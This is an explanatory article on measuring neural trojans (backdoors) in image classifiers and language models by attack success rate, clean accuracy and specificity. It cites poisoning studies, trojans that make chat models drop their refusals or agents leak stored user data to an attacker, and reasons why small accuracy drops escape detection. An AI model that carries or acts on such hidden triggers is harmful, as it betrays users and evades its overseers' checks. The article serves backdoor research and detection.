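# Attack success rate, clean accuracy and specificity as measures of a neural trojan

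## What a neural trojan is and what makes one good

A neural trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the output it produces. The name comes from computer security, where a trojan is a malicious program that runs unnoticed while the computer still seems to work well. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) explains the analogy and uses "trojan attack" and "backdoor attack" interchangeably. Researchers judge a trojan by its attack success rate (how often the trigger works), its clean accuracy (how well the model does without the trigger) and its specificity (whether other triggers leave the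 model unaffected).

### A trojan in an image classifier and one in a language model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained one to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To the training data they added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, roughly the size of a Post-it note, and labelled these pictures as speed limits. The finished model read 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On pictures without the square its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model that they had trained honestly. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model called it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

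A language model continues text, so its trojan needs a different kind of target. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on a mixture of normal documents and documents in which German text followed a trigger of three Latin-looking words. The resulting model writes English until the trigger appears, then continues in German. Immediately after the poisoning, it switched on almost every triggered prompt. The researchers chose a change of language because it is easy to check objectively, not because it is harmful. In a second experiment, they trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request.

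### How the behaviour gets in

Both of these trojans entered through poisoned training data. The attacker adds doctored examples to the training set, and the model learns the link between trigger and target along with everything else. The attacker may need very little access to do this. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, such as an insider on a data-collection team. Around 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of about 600,000 face photographs gave this attacker a success rate above 90%.

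A very small share of poisoned data is also enough to implant a trojan in a language model. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. However, their pretraining trojans did not survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

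The other way to plant a trojan is to tamper with a model before handing it over. Gu and colleagues describe a user who pays an outside company to train a model, or who downloads a ready-made one and adapts it. The attacker controls the whole training process and may even set the model's internal numbers by hand. The user tests the model on labelled examples that the trainer never saw and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some target. Those examples contain no trigger, so a well-made trojan passes. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a research competition, name model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face as a route for such models.

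TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence community's research agency IARPA, assumed much the same situation. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) assume an organisation that acquires a finished model, knows little or nothing about how others trained it, and must decide whether to trust it before using it. This defender has the model and perhaps some ordinary inputs to run through it, but not the trigger.

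### Notation and the two standard image triggers

Write f for the model, x for a clean input (one with no trigger in it) and y for the correct label of x. Write t for the trigger, h(x, t) for the input that results from inserting t into x, and y_t for the target label. The attacker wants two things at once:

- f(x) = y on clean inputs
- f(h(x, t)) = y_t on inputs that carry the trigger

In the traffic-sign example, x is a picture of a stop sign, y is "stop", t is the yellow square and y_t is "speed limit". For a language model, h inserts a word or phrase into the prompt, and y_t is a target behaviour, such as answering in German, because there is seldom a single correct text to compare with. Reese and colleagues found that random words made more focused triggers than common phrases, which could also turn up in innocent use, but that random words were easier to notice.

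Two kinds of image trigger have become standard in research. A patch, such as a yellow square, replaces the pixels in one small region of the picture. Chen and colleagues introduced the blended trigger, which covers the whole picture faintly, like a watermark. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as triggers.

A single formula covers both. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, describe a trigger by its pattern, a mask that fixes where the pattern goes, and a transparency that fixes how strongly it shows. If one merges the mask and the transparency into a weight w for each pixel, between 0 and 1, the formula is

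h(x, t) = (1 − w) · x + w · t

For a patch, w is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. For a blended trigger, w has the same value over the whole picture. If w = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 200 in the original picture and a pixel of brightness 50 at the same spot in the pattern combine into a pixel of brightness 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. At this weight, the cartoon is plainly visible as a watermark, but the noise is hard to notice.

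Attacks also differ in which inputs they cover. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger sends every input to the same target label. The traffic-sign attack covered only stop signs. Gu and colleagues also built an "all-to-all" attack on handwritten digits, in which the trigger makes the model classify each digit as the next one up. All-to-one attacks are the simplest to score because there is only one y_t to look for. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) used them for all the trojans in its competition datasets.

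### Visible triggers, triggered inputs and trojaned models

"Can anyone detect it?" may mean three different things, and a good answer to one of them says little about the others.

It may refer to whether a person looking at the training data can see the trigger. The random noise above does well by this measure. But the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge note that a nearly invisible trigger can still leave a trojan that purpose-built software finds fairly easily. The software examines the model, so the trigger's visibility to a person need not affect detection.

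Trojan detection can also mean checking whether a particular input carries a trigger. A filter in front of a working model does this as each input arrives. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) uses two error rates to evaluate such a filter. The false rejection rate is the probability that it flags a clean input, and the false acceptance rate is the probability that it lets a triggered input through. A filter can catch an attack only once someone has sent a triggered input.

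The buyer of a model, by contrast, wants to know whether it contains a trojan at all. Mazeika and colleagues call this problem model-level detection. The detector examines an entire network and has no triggered inputs to work with. Attack success rate, clean accuracy and specificity matter most here because they describe the trojaned model itself.

A model-level detector usually gives each model a suspicion score, and researchers grade the detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, the trojaned model has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the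 AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%. An AUROC well below 50% is still informative, because reversing the scores raises it above 50%.

AUROC does not depend on the detection threshold the user chooses. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example would catch two of the three trojaned models and wrongly flag one clean model. A different threshold would trade missed trojans for false alarms, or the reverse, but the AUROC would stay at 89%.

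### Why researchers grade trojans, and on what

The quality of a trojan matters to people who build detectors because they test them on trojaned models they make themselves. The TrojAI teams alone produced 19,264 test models, about half of them with trojans. If the trojans in the test models are crude, a detector can score well and still miss a well-made trojan.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that detectors with high accuracy on trojans of moderate strength perform poorly on others. Mazeika and colleagues observed that recent detectors often exceeded 90% AUROC on existing attacks, but they did not take this as proof that trojans are easy to find. They ran their competition on trojans designed to be harder to detect.

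Crude test models also cause false alarms. A network that keeps getting one category wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and the two look alike from the outside. Reese and colleagues say these false alarms were a major issue throughout TrojAI. They made their test models as accurate as they could so that detectors would have to respond to the trojan rather than to ordinary mistakes.

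A trojan is good if it makes a realistic test case, which requires three things. Its attack success rate should be high, meaning that the trigger produces the target output on nearly every input that contains it. The trojaned model's clean accuracy, or accuracy on clean inputs, should be about the same as that of a clean model, one trained for the same task without a trojan. The trojan should also be specific, meaning that the model behaves normally when the trigger is wrong, incomplete or slightly altered.

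A trojan can meet any two of these and fail the third. The invented figures below are for four versions of the traffic-sign classifier, whose clean counterpart is 90% accurate.

| Version | Stop signs with the chosen sticker read as speed limits | Accuracy on signs with no sticker | Stop signs with some other sticker read as speed limits | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 90% | 1% | nothing |
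| B | 35% | 90% | 1% | attack success rate |
| C | 98% | 70% | 1% | clean accuracy |
| D | 98% | 90% | 85% | specificity |

The trojan in version B mostly does not work. The buyer's accuracy test would catch version C. Version D looks the same as version A to anyone who measures only the first two columns of figures. But D has learned something like "a stop sign with anything stuck to it is a speed limit", so a defender who doesn't know the real trigger could find the trojan by trying a few stickers.

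Studies often leave out the last measurement. According to Pang and colleagues, most assess an attack by its success rate and the drop in clean accuracy. But Chen and colleagues, who introduced the blended trigger in 2017, already listed "attack success rate with a wrong key" among their metrics and wanted it to be 0%. In one of their experiments the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, added digitally to photographs of faces. With 57 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, against 97.83% for the clean model. No other pair of glasses they tried set off the trojan, so it is close to version A, at least for those glasses.

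One variant of the language-switching trojan was less specific. Souly and colleagues measure specificity as near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but different trigger on which the model does not change language. When they trained Pythia on a few batches made up entirely of poisoned text, the attack success rate was high after four batches and clean accuracy did not change. But near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, because the model sometimes switched to German after words that only resembled the trigger.

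## Attack success rate: what is counted and against what baseline

In the notation introduced above, the attack success rate (ASR) is a probability:

ASR = P(f(h(x, t)) = y_t)

where x is a clean input drawn at random from the kind the model will meet in use. Nobody can run a model on all of those, so researchers insert the trigger into a finite set of test inputs and report the share that comes out as y_t. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) writes out both versions, the true rate and its estimate. The BadNets figure of 90.3% was an estimate of this sort.

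A reader who sees "ASR 90%" in a paper can't tell which inputs were tested or what a clean model would have scored on them, and either can change the figure a lot.

### Inputs that already belong to the target class

In an all-to-one attack, some test inputs have the target label to begin with. If the target label is "cat", a photograph of a cat with the trigger pasted on it should come out as "cat" whether or not the model has a trojan, and counting it as a success inflates the ASR. Suppose the trigger works on 80% of inputs from other classes, while the model labels 95% of triggered target-class inputs correctly. If all classes are equally common, the overall rate is

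- with ten classes, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 95% = 81.5%
- with two classes, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 95% = 87.5%

The trojan is equally good in both cases. The inflation is worse for weak trojans. A trigger with no effect, on a model that is 95% accurate and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong labels, would have an attack success rate of 10% with ten classes and 50% with two.

The usual remedy is to leave target-class inputs out of the test. *BITE* (2022) and *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) both do this for text classifiers, and *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) does it "to avoid errors". The useless trigger then scores about 0.6% with ten classes and 5% with two, because it succeeds only on inputs the model would have misclassified as the target class anyway.

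*DHBE* (2023) excludes those mistakes as well. It counts only inputs from outside the target class that the model labels correctly without the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses the same rule, with a variant for attacks with no fixed target that counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose a two-class model mislabels 100 of 1,000 non-target inputs without the trigger, and the trigger then flips 720 of the other 900. If the first 100 stay wrong, the looser rule gives 820/1,000, or 82%, and the stricter one gives 720/900, or 80%. But the stricter rule makes the test set depend on the model, so the ASRs of two models with different accuracy come from different inputs.

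### What a clean model does with the same inputs

These rules don't show why a triggered input changed its label. A sticker may cover the stroke that distinguishes one digit from another, so that any model would misread the digit. To separate such damage from the trojan's effect, one runs a clean model on the same triggered inputs and measures how often it gives the target label. Some triggers make clean models give that label too.

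*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes implanting trojans in models already running in a computer's memory, and lists this baseline for each model. It was 8.93% for handwritten digits and 9.89% for small colour photographs, each with ten classes. For a classifier that sorts PDF files into malicious and harmless, it was 54.07%. These figures are close to the 10% and 50% that a trigger without effect would score if target-class inputs were counted, so the count probably included them.

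Leaving those inputs out lowers the baseline but does not bring it to zero. *WeDef* (2022) derives the baseline for the two-class case, where any non-target input that a clean model gets wrong must be assigned the target label. If the trigger has no effect on the clean model, its "ASR" is therefore 1 minus its accuracy, or 20% for a classifier that is 80% accurate.

With some language attacks, the clean-model rate makes up most of the ASR. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied attacks whose trigger is a property of the whole text. To insert it, the attacker runs a sentence through a program that rewrites it in the style of the Bible, for instance, or with a particular grammatical structure. The researchers trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then gave both the same rewritten test sentences.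 They propose reporting the gap between the two, which they call the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = |ASR of the trojaned model − ASR of the clean model|

The results below are for BERT, a widely used text model. The last row is an ordinary trigger word, for comparison.

| Task | Trigger | Clean model | Trojaned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Bible style | 89.55% | 90.67% | 1.12 |
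| Film reviews | Bible style | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
| Film reviews | Grammatical structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Offensive language | Grammatical structure | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.43 |
| Film reviews | Inserted word | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |

On the hate-speech task, the style attack has an ASR above 90%, but little of that is due to the trojan. Across four styles and three models, poisoning the training data never raised the ASR on this task by more than 4.57 points. Poisoning accounts for much more of the grammatical trigger's ASR, though on film reviews a quarter of that ASR also occurs without a trojan.

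Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for the high clean-model rates. One is that the rewritten sentences are strange. A test based on text probability flagged 21.1% of the rewritten film reviews as unlike the training data, and a model may well get such sentences wrong. The other is that rewriting sometimes changes the meaning. When the target label was "positive", one test sentence read "this is the great work of polanski", which a model would be right to label positive. (*BITE* separately checks that the trigger leaves the true label unchanged.) Strangeness alone can't explain the high rates, because a model that was merely confused by a two-class task would pick the target label about half the time, not 80% or 90% of the time. The rewriting must therefore push sentences towards the target label in some systematic way.

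Subtracting the clean model's rate can understate a trojan's effect, because a clean model that already fails on 80% of inputs leaves the trojan only 20 points to gain. In the Bible-style attack on film reviews, the trojan gained 14.72 of the 20.02 points available, or 74%. On hate speech it gained 1.12 of 10.45 points, or 11%, so the criticism stands there. Taking the absolute value of the difference is also odd, since a trigger that made the target output rarer would raise the score.

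One might also object that a model that fails on 90% of inputs is a problem for the victim whatever the cause. Shen and colleagues partly accept this. They say that such an attack may be presented as an adversarial attack, which fools a model by altering the input and needs no poisoned data. But it should then be compared with the best adversarial attacks, and its high ASR is not evidence of a strong trojan.

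### Confidence, trigger size and number of classes

A count of successes doesn't measure how confident the model was. Pang and colleagues, who used their TrojanZoo platform to compare eight attacks on image classifiers, added a measure called trojan misclassification confidence. It is the model's average confidence in the target label over the triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds. If two attacks have the same ASR, they consider the one with higher confidence stronger. But the average excludes failures, so an unreliable trojan can still score well. In one test, an attack whose trigger imitates a reflection succeeded on only 52.1% of inputs but had a confidence of 1.0.

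*DeBackdoor* (2025) uses a smooth version of the attack success rate (ASR). The ordinary ASR counts each triggered input as 1 or 0, while the smooth version averages 1/(1 + e^(−λδ)) over these inputs, where δ is the model's confidence in the target label minus its confidence in the most likely other label. With λ = 10, a narrow success (δ = 0.1) contributes 0.73 and a narrow failure (δ = −0.1) contributes 0.27. As λ grows, the result approaches the ordinary ASR, and for a well-chosen λ the two had a correlation of 0.9998. The smooth version is useful to a defender searching for an unknown trigger because it rises as a guess improves, even before the model's label for any input changes.

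Pang and colleagues also measured how the ASR depends on the trigger and the data. They made ten trojaned models for each attack and setting, tested each on 100 triggered inputs, and kept the loss of clean accuracy below 3%. Enlarging the trigger from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels on 32×32-pixel images raised the ASR of most attacks by less than 10%. Transparency had a larger effect, with most attacks becoming sharply less successful once the trigger was more than 60% transparent (a weight w below 0.4 in the notation above).

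The number of classes seemed to matter as well. With a small patch at 80% transparency, the BadNets attack had an ASR of 72.4% on a ten-class dataset and 64.5% on a similar one with a hundred classes. Pang and colleagues reason that it is harder to force inputs from many classes into one. But part of the drop may come from how they calculated ASR. They divide successful trials by total trials without specifying whether inputs already in the target class count as trials. One of the eight attacks, which doesn't work with transparent triggers, scored 10.3% with ten classes and 1.0% with a hundred, about what target-class inputs alone would supply. If those inputs were counted, excluding them shrinks the BadNets drop from 7.9 points to a little over 5.

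The same suspicion applies to their results on larger photographs, again with ten classes. With a 7×7 trigger at 80% transparency, six of the seven attacks they tested scored between 11.2% and 12.0%, which probably indicates almost no trojan rather than a weak one. The seventh attack, which adjusts the trigger and the model together, reached 96.6%.

Later image benchmarks kept the ASR but measured it under a wider range of conditions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, complain that papers on new attacks and defences often compare them with only a few earlier methods, on a few models and datasets. They ran 20 attacks and 32 defences under one protocol, with four datasets, four types of model and five shares of poisoned training data, for a total of 11,492 attack-defence pairings.

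### Who decides that an attack on a language model succeeded

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the output is the target label. When the output is free text, a person, a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model has to judge whether the attack succeeded. Few target behaviours are as easy to recognise as the switch to German that Souly and colleagues used.

The simplest judge is a string match, which checks the output for a fixed phrase. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows how this can understate the ASR. The post describes a Llama-2-7B-Chat model trained to answer with a fixed sentence of apology and refusal whenever a trigger appeared. After an attempt to remove the trojan by switching off parts of the network, the ASR measured by exact match fell from nearly 100% to about 65%. But 58 of the 256 outputs contained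 a variation on "We are sorry" instead of the trained wording. When a language model judged whether each output was a refusal of any kind, the ASR was about 99%, so the attempt had achieved almost nothing.

The author checked this judge against 280 hand-labelled outputs. They disagreed on 24, and on review the judge was wrong in 13 cases and the author in 11. The post also proposes measuring how far the trigger reduces the share of good answers, which does not require recognising the target. After a second removal method, the model gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, against 65.63% expected without a trojan. The trojan therefore still spoiled 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%, of the answers that should have been good, although the exact-sentence ASR was below 5%.

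A judge's mistakes don't simply average out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out their effect for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, and the arithmetic is the same for a trojan. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate is then, on average,

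TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. The same problem can arise when comparing two attacks on one model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nonsense strings in a prompt may lead a model to produce rambling answers that common judges misclassify as successes. Many trojan triggers are nonsense strings, so such a judge could show an effect of the trigger where there is none.

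Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and that adds another choice: how many tries the attacker gets. If a prompt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which one jailbreak method got the best of 392 responses and its rival got a single response. The reported ASRs were 89% and 31%. Repeated tries also raise the baseline. An earlier evaluation had found that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of a set of harmful prompts, asked once and without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt, with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. (Many of the supposedly harmful prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on adult dating apps, which is another way to get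 a high baseline.)

### Rates with and without the trigger

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for trojans in language models that generate text, reports each ASR as two rates, one with the trigger and one without it. It also gives both rates for the original, untampered model. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) uses a similar pair but calls the rate on clean inputs the "false trigger rate", a term other authors reserve for the rate on inputs with a wrong trigger.

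Some high ASRs look less impressive when compared with the original model's rate. With a single trigger word, the trojaned Llama-2-7B-Chat reached an ASR of 100% on a task of mislabelling the sentiment of reviews and 94.50% on a task of refusing harmless requests. But the original model already gave the target sentiment on 53.66% of the triggered reviews, while it refused only 0.21% of the triggered requests. The refusal trojan therefore raised the rate by about 94 percentage points, roughly twice the 46-point increase from the sentiment trojan, despite its lower ASR.

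The contrast is sharper for jailbreaking, where the trojan is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. All figures below are for the same trigger word.

| Model | Original model, with trigger | Trojaned model, without trigger | Trojaned model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.32% | 35.40% | 87.88% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 15.79% | 9.09% | 90.91% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.65% | 36.72% | 86.87% |
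| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 83.21% | 57.92% | 89.80% |

Llama-2-13B and Mistral have almost the same ASR. Llama-2-13B refused most harmful requests before the attack, whereas Mistral already complied with 83% of them, so the trojan raised Mistral's compliance rate by less than 7 points. But the trojaned Mistral's compliance rate is 32 points higher with the trigger than without it. This gap is larger because the trojaned Mistral complies less often than the original when there is no trigger, probably because the poisoned training data for this task included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

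The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing against the original model measures what the attacker gained by tampering, which is the purpose of Shen and colleagues' subtraction. Comparing against the tampered model's own behaviour on inputs without the trigger measures how much the trigger controls the model, which is closer to what defines a trojan.

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a report on a few hundred trojaned language models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues add a third condition. They trained models to comply with harmful requests from one collection when a trigger was present, then measured the ASR again on three other collections and found that the trigger still worked. Without such a test, a high ASR might apply only to prompts that resemble the poisoned training examples.

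### Pass marks and sampling error

There is no agreed threshold for a successful trojan. Costales and colleagues note that attackers will define success for themselves, but they call an attack "effective" if its ASR is above 90% and clean accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points, and "highly effective" if the ASR is above 95% and clean accuracy falls by less than 1 point. The 90% threshold is harder to reach on some tasks than on others because the clean-model baselines differ. It requires a gain of about 80 points on the ten-class photographs but only 36 points on the PDF files.

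A test must also be large enough to show which side of a threshold a trojan falls on. If a test uses n independent inputs, the 95% margin of error for a measured rate p is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 90%, that is 5.4 points for 120 inputs, 4.2 points for 200 and 0.6 points for 10,000. Image researchers often have thousands of test pictures, but Li and colleagues describe test sets of 120 prompts for jailbreaking and 200 for refusal. An ASR of 92% on 120 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 87% to 97%, so it cannot show whether the trojan passes either threshold. On the refusal task with Llama-2-7B-Chat, one attack scored 94.50% and another 89.90%. These scores fall on opposite sides of 90%, but with 200 prompts each, the difference could be due to chance.

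Baselines have margins of error too. In *BackdoorLLM*, the original Llama-2 models' jailbreaking rates are 21.05% and 26.32% for the smaller model and 10.53% and 15.79% for the larger. All four are multiples of 1/19, and none is a possible result from 120 single tries. If the sample was 19 prompts, the true rate behind the 26.32% baseline could be between about 12% and 49%.

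## Clean accuracy and false activations on ordinary inputs

Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that a model handles correctly:

CA = P(f(x) = y)

Researchers estimate clean accuracy, like the ASR, on a finite test set. For a language model, they must first decide what counts as correct. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), users ask a factual question and suggest an answer, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito. The trojan makes the model agree with a wrong suggestion if a certain phrase comes first. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the phrase is absent, and it stays at about 88% if the trojan is well made.

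To tell whether a trojan reduced a model's clean accuracy to, say, 88%, one needs the accuracy of a clean model trained in the same way. The experiments in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follow the usual procedure of training an image classifier on untouched data, retraining it separately with 5%, 10% and 20% of the data poisoned, and testing every version on the same clean pictures. The accuracy drop is the difference between the first model's accuracy and that of each poisoned version. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists a "performance drop rate", which compares a model tuned on poisoned data with one tuned on clean data. A fall from 80% to 76% is 4 percentage points but 5% of the clean model's score, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

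Reported drops in clean accuracy are often small. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), a larger share of poisoned data raised the ASR on German traffic signs by 9.64% and lowered accuracy by 0.40%.

### A detector that looks only at accuracy

The buyer's ordinary test exposes a trojan that lowers the model's accuracy by 20 points, as in version C of the traffic-sign classifier. Mazeika and colleagues built a detector on this idea in a paper that accompanied the Trojan Detection Challenge, and used it as one of three detectors to score entries. According to *论文阅读笔记*, a set of Chinese reading notes on that paper, the detector checks only clean accuracy. One can think of it as ranking models by accuracy and treating the lowest as the most suspicious. It needs no triggers and no access to the model's internals.

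Such a detector will flag badly trained clean models too. But its main weakness is that it can't see small drops.

Take an image classifier that is 95% accurate, about the level of the clean photograph classifier that Costales and colleagues used, and test it on 10,000 pictures. The standard error of the result is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.2 percentage points, which makes the 95% margin of error about 0.4 points either way. A buyer who was promised 95% and measures 94.7% has no reason to suspect anything.

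Testing a suspect model and a clean one on the same pictures removes some of this uncertainty, because both face the same hard cases. But training is partly random. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.15, or 0.21 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 16% of pairs of clean models differ by more than 0.3 points, so a drop of that size between one clean model and one trojaned model can't be attributed to the trojan. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tried 500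 seeds with another network, also on CIFAR-10, and found accuracies around 90.5% as common as those around 91.0%.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* uses the same seed for both models, which makes the experiment repeatable but probably doesn't remove this noise. Jordan replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit in a network's starting parameters can make two runs differ as much as two unrelated runs do, although this depended on how long the networks were trained. Poisoning the training data is a much bigger change.

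Most of the variation in accuracy between runs comes from chance in which pictures the test set contains. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02% better than average on the other. The variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures, was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. A real loss of 0.3 points would therefore be detectable on a large enough test set.

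A drop in clean accuracy would also stand out if one had enough models. Suppose that every trojan lowers accuracy by the same amount and that clean and trojaned models both vary as much as Jordan's. Ranking them by accuracy would then give an AUROC of about 68% if the drop is 0.1 points and 92% if it is 0.3. The second figure is good for such a crude method, but it assumes that all the models come from the same training recipe. Competition organisers can arrange that, but a buyer with one downloaded model usually can't, and clean models with different designs may easily differ by several points.

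Costales and colleagues call a trojan "effective" even if it lowers accuracy by as much as 5 points. A 5-point loss is 500 extra mistakes in 10,000 pictures, which is far outside this noise. Their stricter limit of 1 point is a better guide to the size of loss that an accuracy test might miss.

### Odd actions behind a normal average

A model with normal average performance can also show the target behaviour occasionally when no trigger is present, which is called a false activation. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures false activations separately from average performance, in agents that control simulated robots and choose their movements by predicting the results. The trigger is a magenta ball placed in the agent's view, and the target is one particular movement. The usual counterpart of clean accuracy for these agents is clean return, the total reward the agent collects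 without the ball. The trojaned agents kept at least 98.8% of it.

Huang and colleagues argue that the return can't reveal whether an agent sometimes makes the attacker's movement without the ball, because a few such movements barely affect the total. They therefore measure how close each action a comes to the target action a†:

E = ‖a − a†‖ / √d

where d is the number of components in an action, such as separate motor commands. An action counts as the target if E is at most 0.10. The share of decisions without a trigger that meet this condition is

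FTR = P(E ≤ 0.10 | no trigger)

They set a limit of 0.05%, or one decision in 2,000, and also require the average E to be at most 0.10 when the trigger is present. Without the second requirement, a trojan that never works would pass with a perfect score. Of the attacks they compared, only TrojanWorld met both conditions, and it also did so when they measured E just after the ball had disappeared.

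That result comes from a single task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. An episode lasts about 500 decisions, and the study's standard test is ten episodes. If Huang and colleagues used that test here, the limit allows only two stray decisions in total. They acknowledge that the rate also depends on which movement the attacker picked. A clean agent may make some movements quite often because the task calls for them.

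The 98.8% figure can also hide a drop on a single task, because it refers to averages over pairs of tasks. For one type of agent, the average return on the finger task and a walking task was 818.3 with the trojan and 816.9 without it. On the finger task alone, the trojaned agent earned 663.1 and the clean one 679.4, a drop of 2.4%. With ten episodes each, this drop may be due to chance.

Authors use "false-trigger rate" (FTR) in two senses. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) uses it for the share of runs in which an agent misbehaves after seeing only part of a trigger, so its FTR isn't comparable with the rate of false activations on ordinary inputs.

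### How often ordinary queries set off a trojan

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, counted false activations in language-model agents that can call tools, such as a web search. Their trojan sends stored user data to the attacker when a query contains every word of the trigger, in any position. The trigger words are ordinary technical terms, such as "backprop" in a model meant for students of AI. For the count, they ran 5,000 general-purpose queries through each version.

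| Words in the trigger | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Mistral, 12 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The large improvement is from one word to two. After that, the differences come from only a few queries, since 0.1% of 5,000 is five. The queries were also general, whereas people who download a specialised model would ask about its subject and use its vocabulary.

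At a false activation rate of 0.3%, a popular model that answers a million ordinary queries produces 3,000 unexplained events, each of which gives a user a chance to notice that something is wrong. If the attacker sends 100 triggered queries in the same period and 97 of them work, then 3,000 of the 3,097 incidents, or about 97%, happen without the trigger. Someone who asks 50 questions a day would see a false activation about once a week.

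Whether that person notices depends on the trojan's behaviour. A sudden switch to German would be obvious, but Zhang and Pei's trojan leaves almost no sign in the agent's reply, so somebody would have to read the record of the agent's tool calls to detect it.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can prove. If a trojan has a false activation rate of 0.3%, a test of 1,000 clean queries has a 95% chance of producing at least one false activation (1 − 0.997^1000). In general, if n clean queries produce none, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that fill in a text's words in no fixed order, uses 100 clean prompts per setting. Zero false activations in a test of that size would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, or 30,000 false activations per million queries.

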